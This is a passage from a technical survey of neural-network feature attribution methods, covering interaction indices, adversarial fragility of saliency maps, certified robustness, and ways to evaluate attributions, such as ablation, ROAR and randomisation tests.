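In another review, several negative adjectives interacted positively with one another because the score saturates. Once one adjective has made the review negative, each further one lowers the score by less, so together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

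### Shapley interaction indices

Game theory offers a measure of joint effects that doesn't need derivatives. Let v(T) be the network's output when only the features in the set T are present and the rest are masked. The joint effect of features i and j, given T, is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all sets T of the other features, giving each set size the same total weight. The Banzhaf interaction index instead weights every set equally. With only two features, T is empty, so both indices equal 1 for x₁x₂, 0 for the average and −1 for min(1, x₁ + x₂).

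These values have the same signs as those from Integrated Hessians but different sizes. For x₁x₂, Integrated Hessians count half of the output as a joint effect, and the Shapley interaction index counts all of it. The index measures how the output changes when a pixel is entirely absent, while Integrated Hessians measure how it changes as the two pixels brighten together. Both are correct under their own definitions, so how strongly pixels act together depends on how strength is defined.

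Shapley interaction indices and ordinary Shapley values also don't generally sum to the change in output. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe as extending the Shapley value to groups of up to k features, does sum to that change. For x₁x₂ with k = 2, it assigns the whole output to the pair and 0 to each single pixel.

Computing any of these indices exactly requires the output for all 2ⁿ sets of n features, which takes a lot of computation unless n is very small. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), for instance, applies the same calculation to five components of a language-model agent, rather than to input features, and tests all 32 combinations. The paper finds 183 cases in which adding a component helped more when others were already present, and concludes that choosing components one at a time is unreliable.

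A photograph cut into 14 by 14 patches already has about 10⁵⁹ combinations, so larger inputs require estimates. *SPEX* (2025) aims to scale interaction scores to large language models. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use a simpler model as a stand-in. Their method, ProxySHAP, has three steps:

1. Mask random sets of features and record the network's output for each.
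2. Train a collection of decision trees to predict these outputs from the list of features that are present.
3. Compute the interactions in the trees exactly, and correct them where possible with an estimate based on the trees' errors.

The exact calculation is fast because two features can interact in a tree only if they are on the same path from root to leaf. Across 54 data sets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier methods, whether with few or many calls to the network.

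The correction in the last step becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. For pairs, the upper bound on its variance is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of sampled sets, and the bound grows faster for larger groups. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. Without it, the scores describe the trees, so their accuracy depends on how closely the trees approximate the network.

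One of their examples is SigLIP-2, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. With 2,048 calls to the model, ProxySHAP estimated the interactions between parts of the image and parts of the caption. A saliency map could highlight the right words and the right patches, but it couldn't show which word goes with which patch.

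## Do the combined maps stay steady when the input changes slightly?

Faint random noise in the input can change a gradient sharply, and an attacker can search for small changes that distort the map far more. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input or along a path makes a map somewhat steadier, but some of the steadiest maps are steady partly because they distinguish so little between pixels.

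### Attacks on the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked saliency maps while keeping the predicted class the same. Their attacker may change every pixel value by a small amount, such as 8 brightness levels out of 255, and pursues one of these goals:

- The top-k attack lowers the share of saliency held by the k pixels that originally scored highest.
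- The targeted attack raises the share inside a chosen region.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can.

Each attack takes 300 small steps towards its goal and, among the images that still get the original label, keeps the one whose map changed most. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear piece, so it doesn't show the attacker how to change the map. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network that used SoftPlus instead of ReLU, and the resulting images still altered the original network's maps.

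The experiments tested SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, on 512 photographs. In one example, a slight change to the image, designed to redirect the map, moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it. Plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients (IG) were all vulnerable to such attacks, though IG was the most resistant.

Even after random changes of 8 levels, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000, whichever method produced the map. This figure exaggerates the visible change, because a thousand pixels are only about 2% of the image and neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without visible effect. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

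### Why the map moves while the prediction stays

Let g be the gradient and H the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. To second order, a small change δ to the input has these effects:

Change in output ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Change in gradient ≈ Hδ

An attacker wants a δ that leaves the output alone but points in a direction where the function curves strongly. For example, take

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 50x₁x₂

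At (0, 0), the output is 0 and both gradients are 1. At (0.02, −0.01), the output is still exactly 0, but the gradients are 0.5 and 2, so the share of x₂ in the map rises from 50% to 80%.

A photograph can be changed in many more directions, and tiny changes to many pixels add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a weighted sum followed by a curved function, q(w·x). Changing the input by δ changes every gradient by the relative amount (w·δ)·q″/q′. If all 150,528 weights are equal in size and the weight vector has norm 1, nudging every input by ε makes w·δ equal to 388ε.

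The example is weaker evidence than it seems because every gradient changes by the same factor. Dividing the saliency scores by their total, as in the paper's experiments, therefore leaves the map unchanged. The small input change also alters the prediction. Deeper networks are more vulnerable because a change to the input can alter the map without altering the prediction much. For 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the input direction that changed the map most was roughly perpendicular to the one that changed the prediction score most.

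Averaging makes the maps steadier because it replaces the gradient at one point with a mean over many points. When the input of the one-ReLU network f moves from 0.999 to 1.001, the gradient drops from 1 to 0, but SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.5 changes by only 0.0016. With a reference of 0, the IG attribution equals the output, so it changes by 0.001.

With several features, completeness gives less protection, because credit can move between features while the total stays the same. If the input moves by η, the point a fraction α along the path moves by αη, so points near the reference hardly move. When the curvature is constant, the average gradient along the path changes half as much as the gradient at the input. When the curvature varies, gradient changes of opposite sign along the path can also cancel. This fits the finding that IG was hardest to attack, although Miglani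 and colleagues still saw IG maps change by more than half their size.

A slight change in the input can also completely change an IG map. For max(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0), moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) transfers all the credit from x₁ to x₂, while the output stays at 1. The decoy score is steadier here, staying at 1 for both pixels, because a decoy can make either pixel the larger one.

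But the decoy score can also jump. For f, suppose a decoy may change the ReLU's activation by at most 0.01. If the input is below 0.99, all its decoys lie below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the score is 0. Once the input reaches 0.99, a decoy can reach the flat part, and the score jumps to 1. Taking the range only moves the jump from 1 to 0.99, whereas taking an average would smooth it.

### Adding a constant to every input

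Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the inputs and the network together. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b. If every image shifts by m, replacing b with b − w·m cancels the shift, so all predictions and gradients stay the same. They argue that the saliency map should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

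One test on MNIST shifted the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Maps of plain gradients stayed steady, but maps of gradients multiplied by the input changed because the input values had changed.

The result for IG depended on the choice of reference. Suppose a pixel of brightness 0.75 has a constant gradient of 2. With a reference of 0, its attribution is 1.5. Subtracting 1 from every pixel changes its value to −0.25. A reference of 0 now represents white, so the attribution becomes −0.5. If the reference is instead the darkest value in the data, it moves to −1 and the attribution stays at 1.5.

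Kindermans and colleagues then added a chequerboard to every image. This time IG failed with every reference they tried, and the chequerboard appeared in the maps. SmoothGrad's result always matched that of the method whose maps it averaged.

The map changes because the reference doesn't shift with the input. If the chequerboard is added to the reference too, the differences between input and reference stay the same, as do the gradients along the path, so the map doesn't change. A single-colour reference can't match a patterned shift. Expected gradients would pass both tests if their references came from the shifted training images, because each reference would include the same shift. These tests therefore reveal more about the conventions behind a map than about its response to small changes.

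### Decoys under attack

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust saliency maps with decoy-enhanced saliency score*, an early version of their work on DANCE, tested decoys against the three attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. They set k to 5,000 for the top-k attack, about a tenth of the pixels, and used the bottom-right 4 by 4 pixels as the target region. If x̂ is the attacked image and E its map, their sensitivity measure is

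‖E(x) − E(x̂)‖ / ‖x − x̂‖

A lower sensitivity means a steadier map. But halving every score also halves the sensitivity, so the maps need a common scale before comparison.

Decoys made plain gradients, IG and SmoothGrad less sensitive, and the maps looked more coherent, though Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are not fully resistant to attack. To explain the improvement, they argue that an important pixel's saliency normally varies across decoys, so they suspect an attack when a pixel scores highly in every decoy. Such a pixel gets a low final score because that score is the range of its saliency across decoys.

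If an attack adds the same amount to a pixel's saliency in every decoy, the amount cancels when DANCE subtracts the minimum from the maximum. But the subtraction also cancels a pixel's real influence, however large, if it is constant across decoys. Each pixel's score also depends on only two decoys, those with the highest and lowest saliency, so an attacker who changes the saliency in either of them can change the score.

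In the final version of the paper, Lu and colleagues add a guarantee, Proposition 1. Let δᵢ be the amount by which the attack changes the original saliency of pixel i:

δᵢ = |E(x̂)ᵢ − E(x)ᵢ|

If each decoy of the clean and attacked images stays within a constant multiple of δᵢ of the image it was made from, the attack changes the decoy score by at most δᵢ, so DANCE is at least as steady as the method it enhances.

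This condition is a serious weakness because computing δᵢ requires the map of the clean image, which a user who sees only the attacked image doesn't have. Lu and colleagues could impose the limit in their tests because they had both images. The user could choose a very tight limit to be safe, but the decoys would then barely differ from the input.

A tight limit on how far decoys can be from their images makes the guarantee easy to satisfy, because it forces the decoy scores close to 0. Suppose each patch is one pixel and the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. If every decoy lies within r of its image, both decoy scores lie between 0 and 2Kr, so they differ by at most 2Kr. Setting r = δᵢ/(2K) makes that bound δᵢ, as the guarantee requires. Random noise of the same size would satisfy the same guarantee, since the argument doesn't depend on the matched activations. Where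 the attack leaves a pixel's saliency unchanged, δᵢ is 0, so the decoys can't change that pixel and its score is 0.

The interpretation of these tests also depends on which maps the attacks targeted, which Lu and colleagues don't specify in the main text of the final version. Their explanation refers to pixels that the original methods rank highly because of an attack, which suggests that the attacks targeted those methods. If so, the tests show that damage to the original maps carries over only partly to the decoy-enhanced ones. An attacker who optimised against the decoy score might do better, although the search would be slow because the decoys depend on the image.

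### What a certificate guarantees

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved a guarantee that a user can compute from the given image. It covers every change to the image with a norm of at most ρ, whatever the attack method.

They start from a map with scores between 0 and 1 and average it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let s₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th largest averaged score, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If

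Φ(Φ⁻¹(s₍ᵢ₎) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ s₍₂ₖ₋ᵢ₎

then at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K. The reason is that the change can move Φ⁻¹ of any averaged score by at most ρ/σ. The higher score may fall by that much while the lower one rises, which gives the factor of 2. For example, let K = 100 and 2ρ/σ = 0.2. If the 60th score is 0.90 and the 140th is at most 0.86, at least 60 of the top 100 pixels must stay.

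The average comes from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With 50 copies, a usual number for SmoothGrad, the two scores must differ by at least 0.79 just to allow for sampling error. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies. Even then, the bounds were too weak to be useful for SmoothGrad with absolute gradients rescaled between 0 and 1.

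The sparsified version gives 1 to the highest-scoring pixels (for instance, the top 10%) in each noisy copy and 0 to the rest. A pixel's averaged score is then the share of copies in which it reaches the top 10%. This method produced useful guarantees on ImageNet photographs.

However, the guarantees cover very small changes. Levine and colleagues report them for ρ = 0.03, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ordinary digital photograph with 150,528 values, this allows at most 58 values to change by one brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, as Ghorbani and colleagues allowed, gives a norm of about 12, which is about 400 times larger.

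For larger changes, the evidence comes from attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. Maps from a slightly relaxed form of the sparsified method were clearly steadier than SmoothGrad's, but only about as steady as those from a simple average of squared gradients.

### Smoothing the weights instead

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tries to steady the map without noisy copies. The weights that divide each step's change in output among the features are

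wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of feature i. This is the softmax of the squared gradients. Among all weights with the same weighted average of squared gradients, these are the most even. A small τ concentrates the credit on the features with the steepest gradients, and a large τ spreads it out. The main experiments use τ = 3.

When the input changes by η, the change in the map splits into two terms. The model-response term keeps the weights fixed and measures how the output's rise along the path changes. The weight-variation term keeps the rise fixed and measures how the weights change. For a path of length D, their upper bounds are

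Model response: (L₁ + ½L₂D) · ‖η‖

Weight variation: L₁²L₂D · ‖η‖ / (2τ)

Here L₁ limits how fast the output can change, and L₂ limits how fast the gradient can change. The second bound ignores terms in ‖η‖². Doubling τ halves the second bound but doesn't change the first. Since L₁ and L₂ are generally impractical to compute for deep networks, the researchers chose τ by experiment.

They tested eleven networks, six on ImageNet and five on photographs of pets. On average, the new maps were about 47 times more stable than the next-best method's. Fidelity, which they measured by adding or removing pixels in ranked order, hardly changed. The method led by an average of 0.44% on the ImageNet networks and trailed by 0.40% on the pet networks.

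The factor of 47 partly reflects the scale of the scores. It is an average over three measures, two of which use the raw size of the change in the map, so maps with small scores look steadier. The third divides that change by the size of the map. By that measure, the method's lead on ImageNet ranged from 1.4 to 12.7 times, and it came last of six on one of the pet networks.

Even the third measure favours nearly uniform maps. When the squared gradients are small compared with τ, each of N features gets about 1/N of the change in output, plus a small difference. Only these differences show which features matter. They can fluctuate a lot while the relative change stays low, because the equal share makes the map larger. Rescaling the map for display removes the equal share and magnifies the fluctuations.

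The paper's noise estimates suggest that this happened. For the network ResNet101, they imply pixel-to-pixel noise of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If an output change of 1 were split equally among 50,176 pixels, each would get 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is thousands of times larger than the noise. Neither the scale nor the equal share would affect a comparison of top-ranked pixels, like that of Ghorbani and colleagues, but none of the three stability measures compares rankings.

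The researchers also attacked the new maps directly, by differentiating through the method. The method's average lead was about 90 times, though this test compared it only with IG and a method with weights proportional to the squared gradients. On two of the six networks, the attack changed the new maps slightly less, relative to their size, than random noise had, so it was probably not a strong attack.

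### Stability is not accuracy

A map that gives every pixel the same score for every image is perfectly stable but explains nothing. The entropy-regularised method approaches an equal split as τ grows, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* warns that stability alone doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

A map should also change when the network computes its output differently. Ghorbani and colleagues keep the label the same in their attacks, but the network may compute it differently. They argue that the gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the network itself is fragile.

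For example, the pixel that sets the output of the earlier function max(x₁, x₂) changes when the input moves from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1). To show which pixel would alter the output if it dimmed slightly, a map has to switch from the first pixel to the second. A map that credits both pixels throughout is better for showing what supports the output, since either pixel could nearly sustain it alone.

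If the network is fragile, one can try retraining it instead of correcting the map. Levine and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier to resist attacks on its predictions, but this barely steadied its maps. Under attack, 58.5% of the pixels ranked in the top quarter stayed there, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network. Training against attacks on the map itself raised this overlap above 80%, but did not guarantee that the maps would stay steady. The steadier maps also explain the retrained network, so they don't help someone who needs to understand the original one.

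## How can one tell which map is more accurate?

A steady map can still be wrong, and there is rarely an independent record of what the network relied on to check it against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which features mattered would have no need to estimate their importance.

An input can also matter in more than one sense. For the one-ReLU network f at x = 2, the gradient of 0 correctly gives the effect of a tiny change in x, and the IG attribution of 1 correctly gives the effect of moving x from 0 to 2. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey, who cite this result, caution that such methods often compute different quantities, so disagreement alone doesn't show that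 any of them is wrong.

### Judging by eye

People usually judge a map by whether it highlights the object, which can lead them to choose the wrong one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with altered MNIST digits in which a corner patch reveals the class. The edge detector's neat outline of the digit looks right, even though it doesn't involve the network, while expected gradients correctly highlight the patch.

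The choice of reference matters here too. The patch has brightness 255 · y/9 for the digit y, so it is black when the digit is 0. IG with a black reference would give this patch a score of zero, even though its blackness identifies the class.

Localisation scores quantify the same judgement by comparing the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn. Sarpong and Commey write that these scores conflate plausibility with faithfulness. On the altered digits, for example, a map confined to the digit would get the best localisation score even though it would be wrong.

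The way software draws a map also affects how accurate it looks. The article on baselines adds up each pixel's attributions over the three colour channels, takes the absolute value, and caps the result at the 99th percentile. A pixel with attributions of 1 in red and −1 in blue therefore appears black, and the top 1% of pixels look equally bright.

### Removing pixels

An ablation test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how fast the model's output falls. It doesn't require anyone to judge which pixels matter, but someone has to choose what replaces a removed pixel.

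*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested maps on 1,000 photographs, replacing pixels with the mean colour in one version of the test and with a heavily blurred copy of the image in the other. In the blurred version, maps made with a blurred reference did as well as those made with training images or uniform noise, which had beaten most of the alternatives.

A linear network shows why that match helps. If F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, replacing pixel i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by

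wᵢ · (xᵢ − rᵢ)

This equals the IG attribution of pixel i with r as the reference. IG therefore ranks the pixels in the best possible order for a test that replaces them with the same reference. Suppose the network adds two pixels with brightness 1 and 0.5, and blurring changes them to 0.9 and 0.2. Blacking out each pixel in turn lowers the output by 1 and 0.5, so the first pixel should rank higher. If the test blurs them instead, the output falls by 0.1 and 0.3, and the second pixel should rank higher. Real networks aren't linear, which weakens IG's advantage but probably doesn't remove it.

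A measure called infidelity makes the dependence explicit. Sarpong and Commey give the definition, which comes from Yeh and colleagues:

E[(Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input and φᵢ is the score of feature i per unit of change. A lower value means that the map better predicts how the output responds to I. But the best map depends on which changes one draws. For f at x = 2, lowering x by 0.5 has no effect, so the best φ is 0, which is the plain gradient. Lowering x by 2 lowers the output by 1, to 0, so the best φ is 0.5, which is the average gradient that IG computes.

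Removing pixels one at a time has another weakness, because the neighbours of a removed pixel still reveal roughly what it was. The article on baselines therefore also removed a whole box around each map's centre of mass. All the references then did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, probably because photographers put the object in the middle, where a random map's centre of mass also falls.

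The most serious objection is that the network was never trained on images with missing pixels. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

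However, this doesn't settle the argument over ablation tests in IG's favour, because IG and expected gradients also feed the network unnatural blends of images, as the article on baselines points out.

### DANCE's fidelity measure

In the final version of their paper, Lu and colleagues keep the top 20% of features in each map, set the rest of the image to zero, and compute the fidelity score as the negative logarithm of the class score for the resulting image. Every map therefore keeps the same number of features. If they had only rescaled each map's scores to between 0 and 1, a map that gave every pixel a 1 would have left the whole image visible and scored best.

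The resulting images, with about 10,000 pixels of a photograph on a blank background, are still very unlike anything the network was trained on. They resemble a cropped object if the kept pixels form one region and noise if the pixels are scattered. A map can therefore gain fidelity by becoming more clustered, even if it is no more accurate about the network. Lu and colleagues could have controlled for this directly by blurring the original map, but they did not include that among their alternatives.

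Setting pixels to zero also implicitly makes zero the reference value. Keeping a pixel that is already zero changes nothing, so a map that marks such pixels as important wastes part of its 20%, even if the network depends on them.

The logarithm also distorts averages over images. A map that raises the class probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 improves its score by 4.6, the same as one that raises it from 1% to 100%, even though the network still doesn't recognise the object in the first case. A few such images can dominate the average of a small sample.

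### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy for the unfamiliar images, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"):

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

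The better the map, the further the model's accuracy should fall when the features it ranks highest are removed. The first test of this used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and ranked them in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top. Accuracy fell quickly when the model was not retrained, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

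They then tested 18 kinds of map on three large image collections, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients and IG with a black reference did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. So did guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, and often worse than a single gradient map. But averaging the squares of its noisy gradients, or taking their variance as VarGrad does, beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

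Part of the difference comes from the sign. Squaring a single map, with no noisy copies, was enough to lift it slightly above random. Squaring can't change the order of absolute values, so the gain presumably came from strongly negative pixels, which move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The rest depends on how one combines the copies. The table shows the result for three imaginary pixels:

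| Gradient across 100 copies | Average | Average of squares | Variance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in every copy | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in half, −1 in half | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 in one copy, 0 in the rest | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 10 |

Averaging did poorly, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the range works better than averaging for decoys. Like the variance, the range ignores a constant gradient, and the success of VarGrad suggests that this does little harm in these networks. Hooker and colleagues observed that the mean gradient was often small compared with the mean square, in which case squares and variance give nearly the same map. They did not test decoys, though, and the last row of the table shows that a single unusual copy can dominate a range.

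ROAR can also give a correct map a poor score. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of two highly correlated features, of which the network uses only one. A correct map highlights the feature the network uses. When that feature is removed, the new network learns to use the other, so accuracy hardly falls. ROAR measures what a network could learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original network used.

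### Blurring a map improves its score

IG also did badly under retraining in later experiments on CIFAR-10, even though, as *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes, it satisfies completeness. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't drop until the test had removed 70% of the pixels that IG ranked highest. The same paper also gives a reason to be cautious about the test, because its own method did slightly worse than two others with smoother maps, and smoothing its map closed the gap.

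*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) followed this up with pixel rankings that don't depend on any network. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy. Removing one random rectangle of the same total area left it with 28%. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Scattered gaps, unlike a large hole, are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels.

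They then slightly blurred existing maps. In 76 of 81 comparisons, accuracy after retraining fell further with the blurred map, so it counted as better. ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such biases, gave the same result in 78 of 81. Even without blurring, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the data set and the share of pixels removed.

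Song and colleagues argue from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that blurring a map can't add information about the network. That is true, but it doesn't prove that the blurred map is less accurate. Averaging several noisy thermometer readings also discards information, but it usually gives a better estimate of the temperature. The random rectangles are stronger evidence because they contain no estimate that blurring could improve.

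This casts some doubt on the success of squares and variances. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Some of their lead may come from the shape of the removed regions. To separate this effect from the accuracy of the maps, one would have to compare each map with equally smooth random masks. Song and colleagues recommend at least reporting smoothness alongside the ROAR score.

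### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. Sarpong and Commey describe two tests of this, both by Adebayo and colleagues. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and the other trains a network on data with shuffled labels. A method passes if its map changes substantially. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of published results, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG pass both tests, while guided backpropagation fails both.

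IG's result depends on the reference. The digits in Shih and colleagues' test stayed visible with a black reference, because random gradients multiplied by a picture of a digit still look somewhat like a digit.

A method can pass both tests without explaining anything. For example, one that used the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass because it would produce a new map for every network. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

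Passing the test may not even be necessary for a map to be accurate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes another altered MNIST, in which the brightness of noise scattered across each image indicates the class. Expected gradients produced maps for a network with over 99% accuracy that looked just like those for an untrained one. The test would therefore reject the method, even though the map for a network that relies on scattered noise should look like scattered noise. The example is contrived, but nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary photograph looks like.

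### Tasks with a known answer

One can also build a task where the answer is known. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text by Bastings and colleagues, who plant words that reveal the label, confirm that the trained network relies on them, and check whether the map ranks them near the top. Confirming reliance is essential because a network may not use every feature that carries information, as the pair of correlated features showed. A planted clue is unusually strong and simple, so a method that finds it may still miss a subtle one.

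Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three known equations from 1963 that weather researchers often use as a test case. They trained a small network to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead. From the equations, they calculated the true derivatives, which measure how the future state responds to small changes in the present one. They put these derivatives into the formulas for plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and IG to produce a correct map of each kind for comparison with the network's maps.

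With one exception, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the answer key for their own kind of map, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a key for another kind. A test with a single answer key would therefore have judged methods inaccurate when they had correctly produced a different kind of map.

The network's forecasts were nearly perfect, but its maps matched the keys worst in the stable regions, where it forecast best. Errors don't grow there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still predict well. A poor match with the key doesn't by itself count against the map, because software computes a network's gradient essentially exactly. Where a gradient map disagrees with the physics, the network has learned something wrong and the map shows it correctly.

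### Comparing references on other kinds of data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared six kinds of reference on five tabular data sets, including spam emails, card fraud and motion sensor readings. They ranked features with IG and three other methods, replaced the top-ranked features with random noise, and measured how much the predictions worsened. No reference was consistently best. Constant values, blurring, Gaussian noise and samples of training data often did well, while uniform noise and the valid value farthest from the input often did no better than a random ranking.

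Uniform noise had done well on photographs, so results for references don't transfer reliably from one kind of data to another. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise in a table falls too far outside the real data. Blurring has little meaning in a table because the columns have no natural neighbours, so the team blurred each row under 1,000 random orders of its columns and averaged the results. This pulls every value towards the row's mean, which probably explains why the blurred and constant references performed almost identically.

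The reference seemed to matter less for brain recordings. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a network to detect depression from 19-electrode recordings of 140 people. Changing the reference left IG's ranking of the electrodes much the same.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, they compared a reference of zeros with one they describe as Gaussian noise in one place and as specific to each subject in another. If it was noise with the mean of the training data, it was centred on zero, because they had normalised the recordings, so similar results are unsurprising. Second, they averaged the absolute scores over time, recordings and people before ranking the electrodes, so individual maps could differ a lot without changing the ranking. The choice of method mattered more. The rank correlation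 between DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44. But DeepSHAP used 40 training samples as its references, so some of that gap may come from the references.

A climate example that Higgs and colleagues take from Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) suggests that one has to choose a question before asking which map is most accurate, because each reference answers a different one. A network estimates the average global temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. With a reference of 0°C everywhere, IG explains why the estimate is 15.4°C and not 0°C, and highlights much of the tropics and subtropics. With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the reference, it explains why 2022 was warmer than that period, and highlights land and midlatitude oceans. With the year 2025, it explains a difference of only 0.3°C, and the map is faint.

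The same caution applies to the comparison by the developers of Spectral IG, in which the best reference for photographs changed with the method.

### A procedure for checking a map

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items that a study should report, from the model and its output to the known failure modes. Combined with the tests above, it suggests the following procedure for IG and its relatives:

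1. Write down the question, including the output to explain (a logit or a probability, and for which class) and what counts as a feature. "Why an apple and not an orange?" is a different question from "What does the network need in order to see an apple?"
2. Choose references that express the question. For the apple, these might be oranges in the first case and images without any fruit in the second. Report the values, or the distribution and the number of samples.
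3. Check completeness. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in output, use more steps or samples. If the difference itself is close to zero, shares of it mean little.
4. Plot the output along the path. This takes only forward passes through the network. If the curve is flat from end to end, the reference may lie on the same plateau as the input. If it rises early and then stays flat, compute the attributions for the two parts separately, to see how much of the map comes from the flat one.
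5. Vary the reference within the limits of the question, for example by using different oranges. Then repeat the calculation with new random seeds. The seeds show the sampling error, and the references show how far the answer depends on a choice that the question left open.
6. Report the spread of each important feature's score or rank, and not just the average map.

The last step matters because an average can hide a clear pattern. In the earlier example of a network that recognises apples by shape and colour, colour gets all the credit when the reference is an orange, and shape gets all of it when the reference is a red chilli, which shares the apple's colour but not its shape. Averaging the two maps gives each feature 0.5, which is wrong for both comparisons.

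The checklist also includes one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. For faithfulness, it makes sense to run an ablation test with at least two kinds of replacement, using a random ranking and a blurred copy of the map as controls. For stability, comparing rankings is safer than measuring raw changes in scores, which can make maps with small scores look more stable than they are, as happened with entropy-regularised IG. If only a few features are in doubt, one can also change them and check the model's output directly.

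When two methods still disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output with the same features and references, then recomputing each with a larger compute budget. Only a disagreement that remains after these steps can be attributed to the methods themselves.

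## What can no choice of reference input settle?

A bank's network scores a loan application, and the applicant's income gets a large positive attribution. The applicant will probably conclude that a slightly higher income would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from integrated gradients (IG), expected gradients and Shapley values don't justify this conclusion, whatever the reference input. If the network comes from a rich enough class, no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in a feature.

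### Rising and falling with the same attribution

A network with one feature and at most one ReLU shows the problem. With a reference of 0 and an input of 1, compare these functions:

- Rising: x
- Flat: 1.25x − 1.25 · ReLU(x − 0.8)
- Falling: 1.5x − 2.5 · ReLU(x − 0.8)

| | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | IG attribution at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
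| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

All three outputs go from 0 to 1, so by completeness IG gives the only feature an attribution of 1 in each case. The plain gradient, which IG was meant to correct, differs between the functions, with slopes of 1, 0 and −1 at the input.

A reference of 0.9 would also separate them, giving attributions of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. But it works only because it is so close to the input that IG nearly reduces to the gradient, which makes saturation a problem again. For a function with its corner at 0.95, the attribution could still be misleading about changes smaller than 0.05.

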